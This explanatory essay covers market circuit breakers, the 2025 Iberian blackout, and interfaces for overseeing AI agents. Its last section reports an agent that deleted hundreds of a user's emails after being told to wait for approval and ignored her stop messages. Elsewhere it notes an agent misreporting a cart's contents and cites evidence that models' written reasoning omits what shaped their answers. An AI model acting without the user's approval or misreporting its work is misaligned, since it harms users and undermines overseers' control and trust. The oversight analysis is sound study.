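Market-wide trading halts are meant to give people time to think. The US industry adopted them after the crash of October 1987, when the Dow Jones index lost 22.6% in a day. IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers (Part 1)* (2020) gives their stated purpose as providing investors with more information and a better opportunity to assess it. According to MarketBeat, the rules in force in 2020 stopped trading for 15 minutes when the benchmark index had fallen by 7% and again at 13%, and closed the market for the day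 at 20%. Each market applies the halt through its own rules, and Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) cites separate ones for FINRA, Cboe and CME.

Critics argue that when investors know what triggers a halt, nervous ones sell before they lose the chance, which brings the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which volatility and trading rise sharply as a halt approaches, and reports market data that support it. According to MIT Sloan, investors who hold shares during a halt cannot respond to news, so they are less willing to hold them beforehand, and the price has to fall further to attract buyers.

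In January 2016, China's exchanges introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% move in the main index and a full-day closure after 7%. Both took effect on two of the first four trading days, and the authorities then suspended the system. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that the halts failed to stabilise prices and contributed to volatility. The thresholds were probably part of the problem, because when trading resumed after the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would lock investors in until the next day.

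Evidence from Europe is more favourable. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* examines 3,271 brief interruptions on two European markets and reports that trading became calmer as prices approached the trigger, whether or not traders knew where it was. These halts affected individual securities, so investors could still trade others.

The United States used its market-wide trading halt four times in March 2020. *Circuit breakers and market quality*, published by the World Federation of Exchanges, found that traders held back just before the halts and that selling pressure eased afterwards. The federation represents the exchanges that operate such halts, but its analysis used detailed trading data. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy thought prices seemed to fall faster near the 7% threshold, but it also quoted the New York Stock Exchange's observation that the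 market steadied near that level on three of the four days. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found higher volatility just after trading resumed, but also more buying of the shares that had fallen most.

The four halts at the start of the pandemic cannot settle the question, because nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without them. The S&P 500 still fell 7.6% and 9.5% on two of those days, according to Fortune's *Shut down! Why the world's stock markets kept going quiet last week* (2020). Together, the studies suggest that the risk of a magnet effect depends on how long investors expect to be unable to trade. They have a strong reason to sell early if trading might close until the next day, but almost none if it might pause for five seconds.

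The choice between a halt and a price limit may matter less for simple errors. In a computer simulation of mistaken orders for a single share, *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) found the two equally effective when their settings matched. The price limit did worse when the period it covered was shorter than the time orders normally stayed open, and many sell orders piled up at the lowest permitted price.

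Most errors by individual firms would not trigger a market-wide halt. European shares fell by about 4% during the Citigroup incident, well short of the 7% fall that triggers a halt in the United States. Knight lost $460 million while buying some shares and selling others.

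## The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their electricity supply. The grid collapsed in about 90 seconds, and restoring it took up to 16 hours. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), written for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes the blackout as Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage. Control-room staff had equipment that could have lowered the voltage, but they had to connect it by hand.

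### How a grid controls its voltage

Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through the grid. Spain's largest transmission lines are designed to run at about 400 kilovolts (kV). Equipment can malfunction if the voltage is too low and suffer damage if it is too high.

Voltage depends on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth between the grid and the equipment connected to it without doing useful work. Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, explains that equipment that "produces" reactive power raises the voltage and equipment that "consumes" it lowers the voltage. A shunt reactor (unrelated to nuclear power) is a large coil that consumes reactive power, so connecting one lowers the voltage. Reactive power travels poorly over long distances, so the reactor has to be near the place where the voltage is too high.

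Power lines produce a fairly constant amount of reactive power, but the amount they consume grows with the square of the current. Lightly loaded lines therefore produce more than they consume, which pushes the voltage up. Suppose a busy line produces 100 megavars (the unit of reactive power) and consumes 120. If the current halves, consumption falls to 30, so the line goes from consuming 20 megavars overall to producing 70.

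Staff at Red Eléctrica, Spain's grid operator, decide which power plants must run to support the voltage, and they switch lines and reactors on and off, which takes minutes. In the meantime, automatic regulators at conventional power plants adjust continuously. Protective devices can act within a fraction of a second, disconnecting a generator, line or transformer when a reading passes a set limit. They protect that equipment, whatever the effect on the rest of the grid.

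### The oscillations and the response

Wind and solar plants were supplying about 70% of Spain's electricity that day, much of it from the south-west, where few conventional plants were running. One plant that Red Eléctrica had scheduled to control voltage became unavailable the evening before, and staff did not get a replacement running in time. As a result, fewer large generators were controlling voltage than on any other day in 2025, according to EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026). The Spanish power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for the review, and both have an interest in how people judge Red Eléctrica.

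The voltage began to vary widely at about 10:30. EPRI counts more than 100 manual switching actions that morning, mainly of reactors and lines. Staff switched one reactor in the south six times in three hours. In one ten-minute period, they disconnected 17 reactors and reconnected five lines.

Two oscillations followed. From 12:03 to 12:08, voltage and power in Spain and Portugal rose and fell 0.63 times a second. Investigators traced this oscillation to power electronics in southern Spain. From 12:19 to 12:22, generators in Spain and Portugal swung against those in eastern Europe about once every five seconds, a pattern grid operators already knew.

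Staff reconnected ten lines and reduced exports to France. They also set a direct-current link to France to export a constant amount of power. Because the voltage had dipped, they disconnected some of the reactors that lower it. These measures stopped the oscillations, but less power was now flowing over more lines, which raised the voltage, and fewer reactors were connected to bring it down. By 12:32 the voltage had settled below 420 kV.

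### The last 90 seconds

The times and figures below come from Bialek and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

| Time | Event | Megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large wind and solar plants reduce their output | About 500 |
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Smaller wind and solar units disconnect or reduce their output | 208 |
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Local grids draw more power, partly because rooftop solar panels disconnect | About 317 |
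| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, cutting off several plants | 355 |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect | 727 |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect | 928 |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
| 12:33:20–12:33:21 | Alternating-current lines to Morocco and France disconnect | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects, and the blackout is complete | |

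These losses come to about 2,700 megawatts, not counting the extra demand on local grids. That is roughly a tenth of the 25,638 megawatts of demand that Spain lost in the blackout, according to Digital Substation.

Each loss of generation made further losses more likely. Spanish rules required wind and solar plants to consume reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. At the highest proportion EPRI describes, about 0.2 megavars per megawatt, a 500-megawatt drop in output could remove about 100 megavars of consumption just when the grid needed more. The lines also carried less power, which raised the voltage further, and protective devices then disconnected more plants.

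### Switching reactors by hand

At 12:32, about 58% of the capacity of Spain's shunt reactors was connected. Staff had been connecting reactors after the oscillations, which helped to steady the voltage until then. They could reverse their earlier decision to disconnect reactors, but they could not connect the rest in time because they had to assess the situation and then switch each reactor manually.

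In some places the voltage rose by more than 15 kV in 30 seconds, enough to go from 420 kV, the usual European maximum, to Spain's limit of 435 kV. Suppose staff had noticed the rise immediately, at 12:32:00, taken 60 seconds to decide which reactors to use, and needed 10 seconds to connect each one. The first would have come on at 12:33:10 and the third at 12:33:30, six seconds after the blackout was complete. Their response time would have exceeded the time budget.

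Operators would also have found it hard to recognise this rise as an emergency. On 22 April, the voltage in the south-west had risen by about 20 kV in less than two minutes, passing 440 kV in places, without causing a blackout. EPRI warns that operators can get used to readings outside the limits when nothing serious follows.

Staff had far longer to make the grid less vulnerable. By about 10:30, high voltage had caused some large electricity users to disconnect. EPRI asks why staff did not then start more hydroelectric plants, which can start quickly, control voltage and damp oscillations. In recorded calls, Red Eléctrica's operators discussed the shortage of suitable generators in the south and described the market's price-based order for choosing plants as an obstacle. It is unclear from the recordings whether they thought they were allowed to override that order.

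### What the control room could see

Staff could see the voltage on the transmission grid, but this did not reliably indicate the voltage at many of the plants. Several plants shared transformers that connected them to the 400 kV grid from a 220 kV network, which had its own limit of 245 kV. Suppose such a transformer is set so that 400 kV on the grid side corresponds to 230 kV on the plants' side. If the grid side jumps to 430 kV, the plants' side rises to about 247 kV, which is over its limit even though the grid voltage is still within Spain's limit. The transformer can correct this by changing its setting, but it typically waits 10 to 60 seconds first.

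Staff also had no live display of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were supplying, pv magazine reports. They needed this figure most to judge how much margin was left. Even the companies running local grids had no actual output data for generators below 1 megawatt, most of them rooftop solar panels. When these panels disconnected, customers could appear to be using more power.

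Control rooms often use software that predicts which faults could destabilise the grid. EPRI says these tools typically update every 5 to 15 minutes, so if staff switch many lines and reactors in ten minutes, the last result may be out of date. Public reports do not establish which tools Red Eléctrica had or what they showed that day.

The panel could not determine why many of the plants disconnected, because their owners said they had no fault records.

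### Causes and responsibility

The panel identified several causes rather than a single root cause, and slow manual switching was only one of them. Renewable plants did not adjust their reactive power as the voltage changed. Several large conventional generators met their reactive power targets less than 75% of the time and faced no financial penalty for missing them. Spain's 435 kV limit left little or no margin before plants could disconnect, and many disconnected earlier than the rules allowed.

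The panel's simulations showed that Spain and Portugal would not have stayed synchronized with the rest of Europe even with much more inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist changes in speed. Critics of renewable energy had blamed a lack of inertia for the blackout. Larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the chain of disconnections. This supports connecting reactors faster, but it does not prove that connecting the remaining ones automatically would have been enough, since they also had to be in the right places.

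According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the panel was not asked to assign legal responsibility, and its members included people from Red Eléctrica and the Spanish regulator, the CNMC. Red Eléctrica responded that it "did not fail". The power companies' association blames Red Eléctrica for running too few conventional generators and not correcting a known weakness, according to Bolsamanía's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026).

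The role of the regulator, the CNMC, complicates the dispute. According to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), Red Eléctrica had identified the need for renewable plants to control voltage and was waiting for regulatory approval to change the rules. The CNMC approved new rules about six weeks after the blackout. It is now pursuing cases against companies on both sides, including three against Redeia (Red Eléctrica's parent company), Iberdrola and ANAT for "very serious" infringements, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026).

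The first proposed fines are for minor infringements. The maximum fine for these is €600,000, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026). The CNMC expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's case until last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026).

### Automatic reactors and other changes

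Power Magazine summarises one of the panel's recommendations as a call for grid operators to control shunt reactors automatically. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) gives a more cautious version, in which operators should analyse such situations in detail and consider a common European approach where appropriate. The panel's recommendations are voluntary.

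About half of France's reactors can already connect automatically when the voltage rises quickly. In Sweden in 2022, 35 devices that produce or consume reactive power switched automatically during a seven-second fault and helped prevent a collapse, although the voltage briefly went too high and too low. A reactor is either connected or disconnected, so a badly chosen trigger could make it switch back and forth or push the voltage too low. Engineers therefore have to decide in advance how far and how fast the voltage must rise for each reactor to connect.

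Spain has concentrated on adding sources of voltage control. Red Eléctrica (2025) authorised the first renewable plants to adjust their reactive power in response to the voltage, in a service that began on 1 January 2026. In July 2026, the CNMC published updated rules for voltage control in the official gazette, the BOE (2026).

The government also approved 65 grid improvements in July 2025, according to *El Gobierno aumenta la resiliencia de la red de transporte* (2025), an announcement by MITECO, the ministry responsible for energy. MITECO also described a later change to the grid plan, which includes 20 new reactors, eight adjustable ones for finer control, and four electronic devices that can quickly supply or absorb reactive power. Ordinary reactors add capacity, but they will help in a voltage rise like that of 28 April only if they can connect within seconds.

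The process for restoring power after a blackout is a separate weakness. *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026) reports that the CNMC criticised Red Eléctrica's coordination of the power stations needed for it and warned that nobody had ever fully tested the process.

### Automatic disconnection

Automatic devices were fast enough on 28 April, but many made the problem worse. Disconnecting protected a plant from the high voltage, but the plant also stopped consuming reactive power, which raised the voltage for the remaining plants. Stop orders had spread selling in much the same way in the 2010 flash crash. Some protective devices had limits set too low, and others acted instantly when a short delay might have let a brief voltage rise pass.

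The grid's emergency system also worked as designed. When too little generation causes the grid's frequency to fall, it cuts off some customers to restore the balance. But those customers had been consuming reactive power, so cutting them off raised the voltage further. Bialek reports that blocking this system would not have prevented the blackout.

The lines to France also disconnected automatically, which kept the failure from spreading to the rest of Europe. Whether a disconnection helped or harmed depended on its effect on the surrounding grid, which a device that measures only local voltage cannot take into account. The panel therefore recommended checking the limits and delays of protective devices against the needs of the whole grid. Longer delays would keep more plants connected during a brief voltage rise, but would also expose their equipment to high voltage for longer.

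## Interfaces for steering AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps by using software tools. A person gives it a goal in ordinary language, and it chooses most of the steps itself. This makes it much less predictable than a protective device on a power grid, which does one narrow job under conditions that engineers set in advance. The person using an agent may not know beforehand what to watch for or correct. Researchers debated how people should control such software long before it worked well.

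### The 1997 debate

At two conferences in early 1997, Ben Shneiderman debated Pattie Maes, who directed a research group on software agents at MIT. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debates.

Shneiderman wanted interfaces that users could understand and predict, so they would be willing to take responsibility for the results. One example, FilmFinder, showed 1,500 films as coloured points arranged by year and popularity. Users moved a slider to remove films that were too long, and the display updated within 100 milliseconds. Another display plotted the records of 4,700 young offenders. Odd lines of points looked like a software bug, but clicking on them revealed a group of drug arrests from one county on one day. Shneiderman doubted anyone could program an agent to anticipate every pattern the eye can pick out in a tenth of a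 second.

Shneiderman also objected that agents surprise people. *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces* argues that when software adapts by itself, users have to stop and work out what it has done, and may not know how to restore the previous state. Designers rarely let users monitor the agents, and usually avoided discussing who was responsible for failures.

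An autofocus camera illustrated the problem by accident. Maes had suggested that the camera, which belonged to Shneiderman, was a kind of agent. Someone was using it to photograph the debate, and most of the pictures came out blurred because the photographer did not know that it focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame. Shneiderman thought that the camera's owner, the photographer and perhaps the manufacturer shared the blame.

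Maes argued that direct manipulation suited an older kind of computer, on which everything stayed where the user had put it. The web changed constantly, many of its users had no training, and people had more and more to keep track of, so she thought they would eventually have to delegate. She also said that even a perfect interface for repairing car engines would not make her want to repair one.

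In Kasbah, an experimental marketplace built by Maes's group, someone selling a CD could tell an agent to ask for $12, accept no less than $9, and hold out for a high price until the end of a two-month period. The agent then negotiated with buyers by itself. The seller did not have to follow each offer, but the preset minimum kept the agent from lowering the price by more than $3.

Maes and Shneiderman both made concessions. Maes called agents and direct manipulation complementary, because users still need a good interface for doing things themselves and for bypassing the agent. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" and accepted that software could adapt in complicated ways behind a predictable interface. For example, a driver turns the key and presses the accelerator, while hidden algorithms adjust the engine to its temperature.

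Maes and Shneiderman had less to offer for systems where errors are costly. When an audience member asked about cockpits and medical systems, Maes replied that she worked on applications where a wrong suggestion hardly mattered, because it would be very hard to make agents that were always right. Shneiderman said that people in an emergency can do only what they have rehearsed, and that they switch off automation they cannot predict.

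Maes was right that people would delegate tasks to agents. But agents now buy things, send messages and change software, so their errors are no longer always minor. This makes Shneiderman's complaint about monitoring more important today than it was in 1997.

### Control and automation as separate dimensions

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, criticised a widely used ten-level scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978. At the top level, the computer decides everything and ignores the human. On this scale, more automation always means less human control. Shneiderman replaced it with a chart that has automation on one axis and human control on the other, and argued that designers should aim for high levels of both.

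The X-29 fits this idea well, because its computers gave the pilot far more control over the aircraft than anyone could have without them. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) describes two ways to get the balance wrong, over-automation and over-control. MCAS on the 737 MAX is an example of over-automation. Spain's hand-switched reactors could be an example of over-control, because people kept a job that a machine would have done in time.

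The chart also includes devices such as airbags, which combine high automation with very little human control. An airbag has to inflate within a fraction of a second, which leaves no time to ask the driver. Engineers control it beforehand by choosing and testing its trigger.

One objection to the framework is that its two axes are hard to measure. A designer could claim a high level of human control because an agent has a pause button, even if nobody ever sees a reason to press it until it is too late. The requirement for "positive human control" over Patriot was just as easy to meet on paper.

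The axes are also less independent when events move quickly. *Human-controllable AI* (2025), which favours the framework, gives the example of trading algorithms that could destabilise a market before anyone can react, making human authority meaningless. A preset limit would help in that case, unlike more buttons, but the chart does not distinguish control set in advance from control exercised in the moment.

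A defender of the older scale could add that the trade-off always remains for a single action. A Patriot battery either waits for consent before it fires or does not. Shneiderman's framework is more useful for a whole system, where designers can give some decisions to the machine and others to the person. An agent might choose which websites to search but leave the purchase to its user.

### What agent interfaces offer

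Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined the interfaces of 22 agent systems. Many of the features they describe carry over parts of direct manipulation:

| Feature | What it gives the user | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Editable plan | A list of steps to check and change before the agent acts | It may leave out choices that arise later |
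| Live view of the agent's screen | Immediate sight of each action | It helps only while someone is watching |
| Activity timeline | A way to catch up on earlier actions | A long record takes time to read |
| Pause | Time to think before the next action | An action already under way may still finish |
| Takeover | Direct use of the browser or file | The user has to know how far the task has got |
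| Undo | A return to an earlier state | It cannot take back a message that someone has read |

Some agents also have a "watch mode", which requires the user to supervise directly while the agent is on a sensitive site, such as a bank's. Feng and colleagues warn that users may still become complacent or distracted, and compare this mode to driver assistance systems that require hands on the wheel. In the Tempe crash, Uber's test operator was in the driver's seat but did not prevent the collision.

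### Editing an agent's plan

Magentic-UI, a research system from Microsoft, combines most of these features. For example, someone who wants tickets to several museums can edit the plan so that the agent uses the museums' own websites, take over the browser if the agent gets stuck, and approve the payment. The agent has to ask before any action it cannot reverse.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested the system with 12 employees of a large technology company, all familiar with agents. Each participant ran three tasks at once. One of nine completed attempts to put a pizza in an online shopping cart was wrong, and five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes were wrong. Ten of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes failed. In six of these, the agent could not find the price for a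 child and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three got the correct answer.

These results come from people and the agent working together, with every control available. The controls were of little use to participants who had not noticed a problem. The agent was also slow, so participants wanted to do something else and come back later. They then faced a long, repetitive record of what it had done.

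*Magentic-UI* (2025), which appears to draw on the same sessions, reports that the agent did not adopt the changes three participants made to its plan. Such an editable plan resembles the old lists of file names that Hutchins and colleagues described, where editing the text on the screen did not change the file.

Plover, from the University of California, Davis, and Bosch Research, ties the plan more closely to the agent's actions. Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *PLOVER*, divide a plan into completed steps C and pending steps U. A correction can change the pending steps but must leave the completed ones alone:

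(C, U) → (C, U′)

If an agent has finished three steps of a seven-step form, the user can change the plan for steps four to seven without making the agent start again. This saves work but does not undo the completed steps. If the agent entered a number in the wrong box in step two, the new plan needs an extra step to fix it, which is possible only if the form still allows changes.

Users can correct Plover by editing the steps, typing an instruction or drawing on a screenshot. Drawing helps when a screen has several similar buttons, since circling one is easier than describing it. All six people in an early study found drawing more precise than words, although several were unsure how their marks would affect the plan. Plover also checks whether the agent is stuck. It proposes a new step only if the agent keeps repeating actions and the screen hardly changes, because either sign alone could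 be harmless.

To test repairs, Venkatesan and colleagues gave Plover 38 computer tasks that another agent had failed. Working alone, Plover did not fully complete 26 of them. The paper's first author then reran those 26, intervening when needed. Seventeen succeeded completely, six partly, and three failed. The tasks needed about two interventions each, none longer than 30 seconds.

The test suggests that about a minute of well-aimed help can rescue many failed tasks. But the person giving it had helped build the system and knew that every task had already gone wrong once. Venkatesan and colleagues present the result as an upper limit rather than what ordinary users would achieve. Some tasks might also have gone better on a second attempt without help, and the test had no comparison to show how many. The hardest cases were those in which an early planning mistake had spread through later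 steps, so it matters how soon a user notices the mistake.

### Following several agents

AgentGUI, from ETH Zürich, is meant for people who run many agents at once. It shows each agent at a desk in a cartoon office. The user can open a desk to see a feed of the agent's actions, a timeline of how it spent its time, and its files. The user can also interrupt an agent with a message, or save a desk and later restore the files and the record of the work.

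Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) compared AgentGUI with an existing dashboard. Eight people answered questions about recorded runs, such as how long an agent had spent on something or which files it had produced. They averaged 90 seconds a question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard (p = 0.023). Accuracy was 93% with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard, although one person's score of 50% on the dashboard accounts for part of that gap.

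Someone with one such question about each of ten agents would need 15 minutes with AgentGUI and 24 with the dashboard. Even 15 minutes is a long time if one of the agents is doing damage. The participants also had an advantage over supervisors, because the researchers told them what to look for. The experiment did not test whether people could spot trouble in a live run and correct it.

AgentGUI can also have a second AI model check an agent's work and send it back with comments. In a test with small models, one check raised the share of finished tasks from 44% to 78% for one model and from 92% to 98% for a stronger one. The automatic scoring checked only that the required files existed, so the results are weak evidence of the work's quality.

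### Sliders for text

Sliders apply direct manipulation to a simpler problem, changing the style of AI-written text. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) lets people drag sliders with labels such as "formality" or "urgency" instead of describing the change in words, as they would have to in a chat window.

DimSteer has the model write 30 versions of a text and records the model's internal state for each, as a long list of numbers. It then finds up to three directions in which these states vary most, and a second model compares texts from the two ends of each direction and gives it a label. Moving a slider pushes the writing model's state along that direction as it writes:

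h′ = h + |h| · (α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …)

Here h is the model's state, |h| is its size, each v is a direction of length 1, and each α is a slider setting between −1.5 and 1.5. With one slider at 0.5, the push is half as large as the state.

Sixteen people revised five texts with the sliders and five by typing instructions. They took an average of 3.2 minutes per text with the sliders and 5.7 with instructions, and were about equally satisfied with how well they had done. Their median rating for effort, on a seven-point scale, was 2 with the sliders and 6 with instructions. Fifteen of the 16 said they would not have thought to ask for the same changes in words. One participant wanted a storm to feel more uncomfortable but did not know how to put it, then recognised what was missing on seeing a slider labelled "dissonance".

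The sliders achieved this without the rapid response that Shneiderman considered essential. A new version took about 15 seconds to appear, 150 times as long as FilmFinder took to update. Much of the benefit seems to have come from showing people what they could change, rather than from speed. The sliders were also imprecise, and participants were divided on whether each changed only what its label described. Most used a view that highlighted the differences from the original, and they could reset any slider. Being able to see and undo changes makes an imprecise control tolerable for a draft, but such a control would be much less tolerable if moving the slider sent an email.

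### Where users struggle

Research prototypes tend to have more controls than the products most people use. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people who had never used an agent try two commercial ones, Manus and OpenAI's Operator. Each person did two of three tasks: planning a holiday, making slides, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal development.

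Fourteen of the 31 users ran into at least one technical failure, such as a website that blocked automated visitors. Operator generally froze without an error message, so many users did not realise that anything had failed. Others blamed the website or themselves. The gulf of evaluation was so wide that users couldn't even tell whether the agent was slow or stuck.

Users were also confused when Operator prompted them to take over to sign in to a slide-making site. Some thought they were supposed to make the slides themselves, and one complained, "You're throwing the job back at me." Another user wanted a pause button for when the agent was "going off the rails". Manus let users send new instructions while it worked, but some held back because they feared it would lose its progress.

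Several users preferred to start again rather than ask for a small correction, and one said removing a block of text seemed to take longer than creating the other seven slides. Some users wanted to see only the finished result, while others wanted regular updates, and both groups had trouble finding the important events in the logs.

Even so, users gave the agents average usability scores of about 70 to 91 out of 100, depending on the task and the agent. People can evidently like an agent they cannot supervise well. Shome and colleagues suggest that novelty may explain part of this. The tasks were also easy, and the researchers had checked them in advance. The products have changed since, and OpenAI has built Operator into ChatGPT, so the faults found in the study may be gone.

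Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, see a similar gap in agents that write software. They argue that researchers have concentrated on what agents can do alone, and that users often have to accept or reject finished work. They want agents to recognise when a task could reasonably go in different directions and offer the user a choice. Asking about every small choice would overwhelm people, as approval prompts already do.

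### Noticing mistakes in a record of actions

After their first study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried shorter ways of showing what an agent had done. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether the agent's answers were right using three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with statements linked to screenshots, and a checklist of what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed.

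| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's approach looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows the approach and hides the details. An agent can take sensible steps to find the aquarium's price list and still copy the wrong price. However, the three summaries were paired with different questions, so some of the difference may reflect the questions' difficulty.

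The third study compared the ordinary Magentic-UI display with a new design that built the checklist into the full record. Twelve new participants judged four answers with each design, two right and two wrong. They judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new design and 35 of 48 with the old one. The published figures imply that they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each design, and that the small improvement came from the two correct answers they rejected only with the old one.

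When participants caught a mistake, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new design instead of 271. But when they missed one, they were more confident in their verdict, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6. This confidence is dangerous because someone who feels unsure may check again before acting on the answer.

Wang and colleagues propose using the average agreement between users' verdicts and the truth to measure how easy an agent's work is to verify. The two designs score 0.73 and 0.77 on this measure, even though people caught only 54% of the wrong answers. Because the average obscures this, catching mistakes and accepting good work need separate scores.

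These studies were small, and newer agents probably make fewer such mistakes, but the remaining ones may be no easier to find. The participants knew their job was to check, and in the third study they had about five minutes for each answer. Someone whose agent has been right the last 50 times is likely to check less carefully, as Bainbridge's account of monitoring would predict.

### When the display does not match the agent

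All of these interfaces depend on an accurate display. In the pizza task, one participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two. The valve light at Three Mile Island misled operators in a similar way.

A checklist can make an agent's mistaken report more convincing. In the third study, the researchers filled in the checklists by hand from the agent's account. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick beside that requirement. A tick from an independent check of the cart would have been better evidence.

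An agent's reasoning is harder to check in this way. The model writes the explanation for each step, and that explanation may not match the computation that led to the step. Feng and colleagues point out that visible reasoning improves oversight only to the extent that it reflects what happens inside the model. Recent evidence suggests that users should not assume it does. Feng and colleagues cite *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), in which Chen, Benton and colleagues found that models' written reasoning often leaves out information that influenced their answers.

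An agent's written reasoning may reveal that it has misunderstood the request, and a user who sees this early can correct the plan. But reasoning that looks sound is weak evidence that the agent is doing the right thing. An interface can give better evidence by showing the shopping cart, the changed file or the recipient of an email directly, and asking the user to approve these instead of the agent's description of them.

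## AI agents that act faster than their users can check

Requiring an agent to get a user's approval protects the user only if the agent waits for it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, told an agent to wait for permission and then watched it delete email without asking.

### The deleted inbox

The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. It is most useful when it has access to nearly everything its user does online, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Yue ran it on a Mac mini and sent it messages from a phone. She asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

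This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but the real one was much larger. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. When a long task fills the context, the agent's software replaces older messages with a summary, a step called compaction. Yue reported that the summary left out the instruction to wait. The agent went on clearing the inbox without waiting.

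Yue could see the agent's commands on the phone as it ran them, but the four messages she sent in about three minutes didn't stop it. She ran to the computer and stopped it there. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026).

| Time | Yue's message | Recognised as a stop command then? | Recognised after the update? |
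|---|---|---|---|
| 6:00 p.m. | A question about what the agent was doing | No | No |
| 6:01 p.m. | "Do not do that" | No | Yes |
| 6:02 p.m. | "Stop don't do anything" | No | Yes |
| 6:03 p.m. | "STOP OPENCLAW" | No | Yes |

OpenClaw's later code change, *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, shows why the messages failed. At the time, the program recognised the command /stop and the single words stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. Capital letters made no difference, but the message had to contain nothing else, so "STOP OPENCLAW" failed where "STOP" would have worked.

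In *I had to run to my Mac mini like I was defusing* (2026), PC Gamer found it odd that Yue never sent the word by itself, and raised the possibility that the incident was not real. But people in a hurry often forget an exact command, especially one they have never needed. The developers also took the problem seriously enough to add three of Yue's four messages to the list within days.

OpenClaw passed any other message to the agent as ordinary conversation. By default, such messages waited until the current run had ended, according to OpenSkyNet's *Command Queue* (2026), a copy of OpenClaw's documentation from that January. If Yue kept this setting, the agent would have received "Do not do that" only after it had finished deleting. If she changed it, the agent may have received her messages during the run and kept deleting anyway.

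Some of the harm was probably reversible, because the commands in Yue's screenshot moved emails to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days. If the agent had instead sent hundreds of emails in those three minutes, much less of the harm could have been undone.

### Requests to stop and enforced stops

A message such as "please stop deleting things" works only if the model receives it, understands it and complies. With a stop phrase, ordinary program code compares the message with a list and ends the run before the model reads it. Ending the process on the computer or revoking the agent's access to the email account also works without the model's cooperation.

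The update added more stop phrases, several languages and tolerance for exclamation marks (OpenClaw, 2026). The whole message must still match a phrase, so "stop deleting my email" would be passed to the agent as ordinary conversation. Looser matching would cause false stops, for example when someone writes "don't stop until you've finished". A stop button avoids this problem. OpenClaw's web page already had one, but Yue was using a chat app, where the user had to remember what to type.

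OpenClaw has since changed its default so that messages reach the agent while it is working. This helps with corrections, but according to OpenClaw's documentation, tools already running finish first. If a single command deletes 500 emails in a loop, the agent won't see a message to stop until the loop ends. For background processes, OpenClaw's *FAQ* advises users to ask the agent to end them, so stopping them again depends on the agent.

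An enforced stop can leave work half done. For example, an agent moving files might have deleted the originals before checking the copies. Someone also has to notice the problem in time to stop the agent. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) therefore warns against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

### Approval prompts

If OpenClaw's software had required a click before every deletion, the agent could not have deleted anything without approval, whatever compaction did to Yue's instruction. The problem with approval prompts is that there are too many of them.

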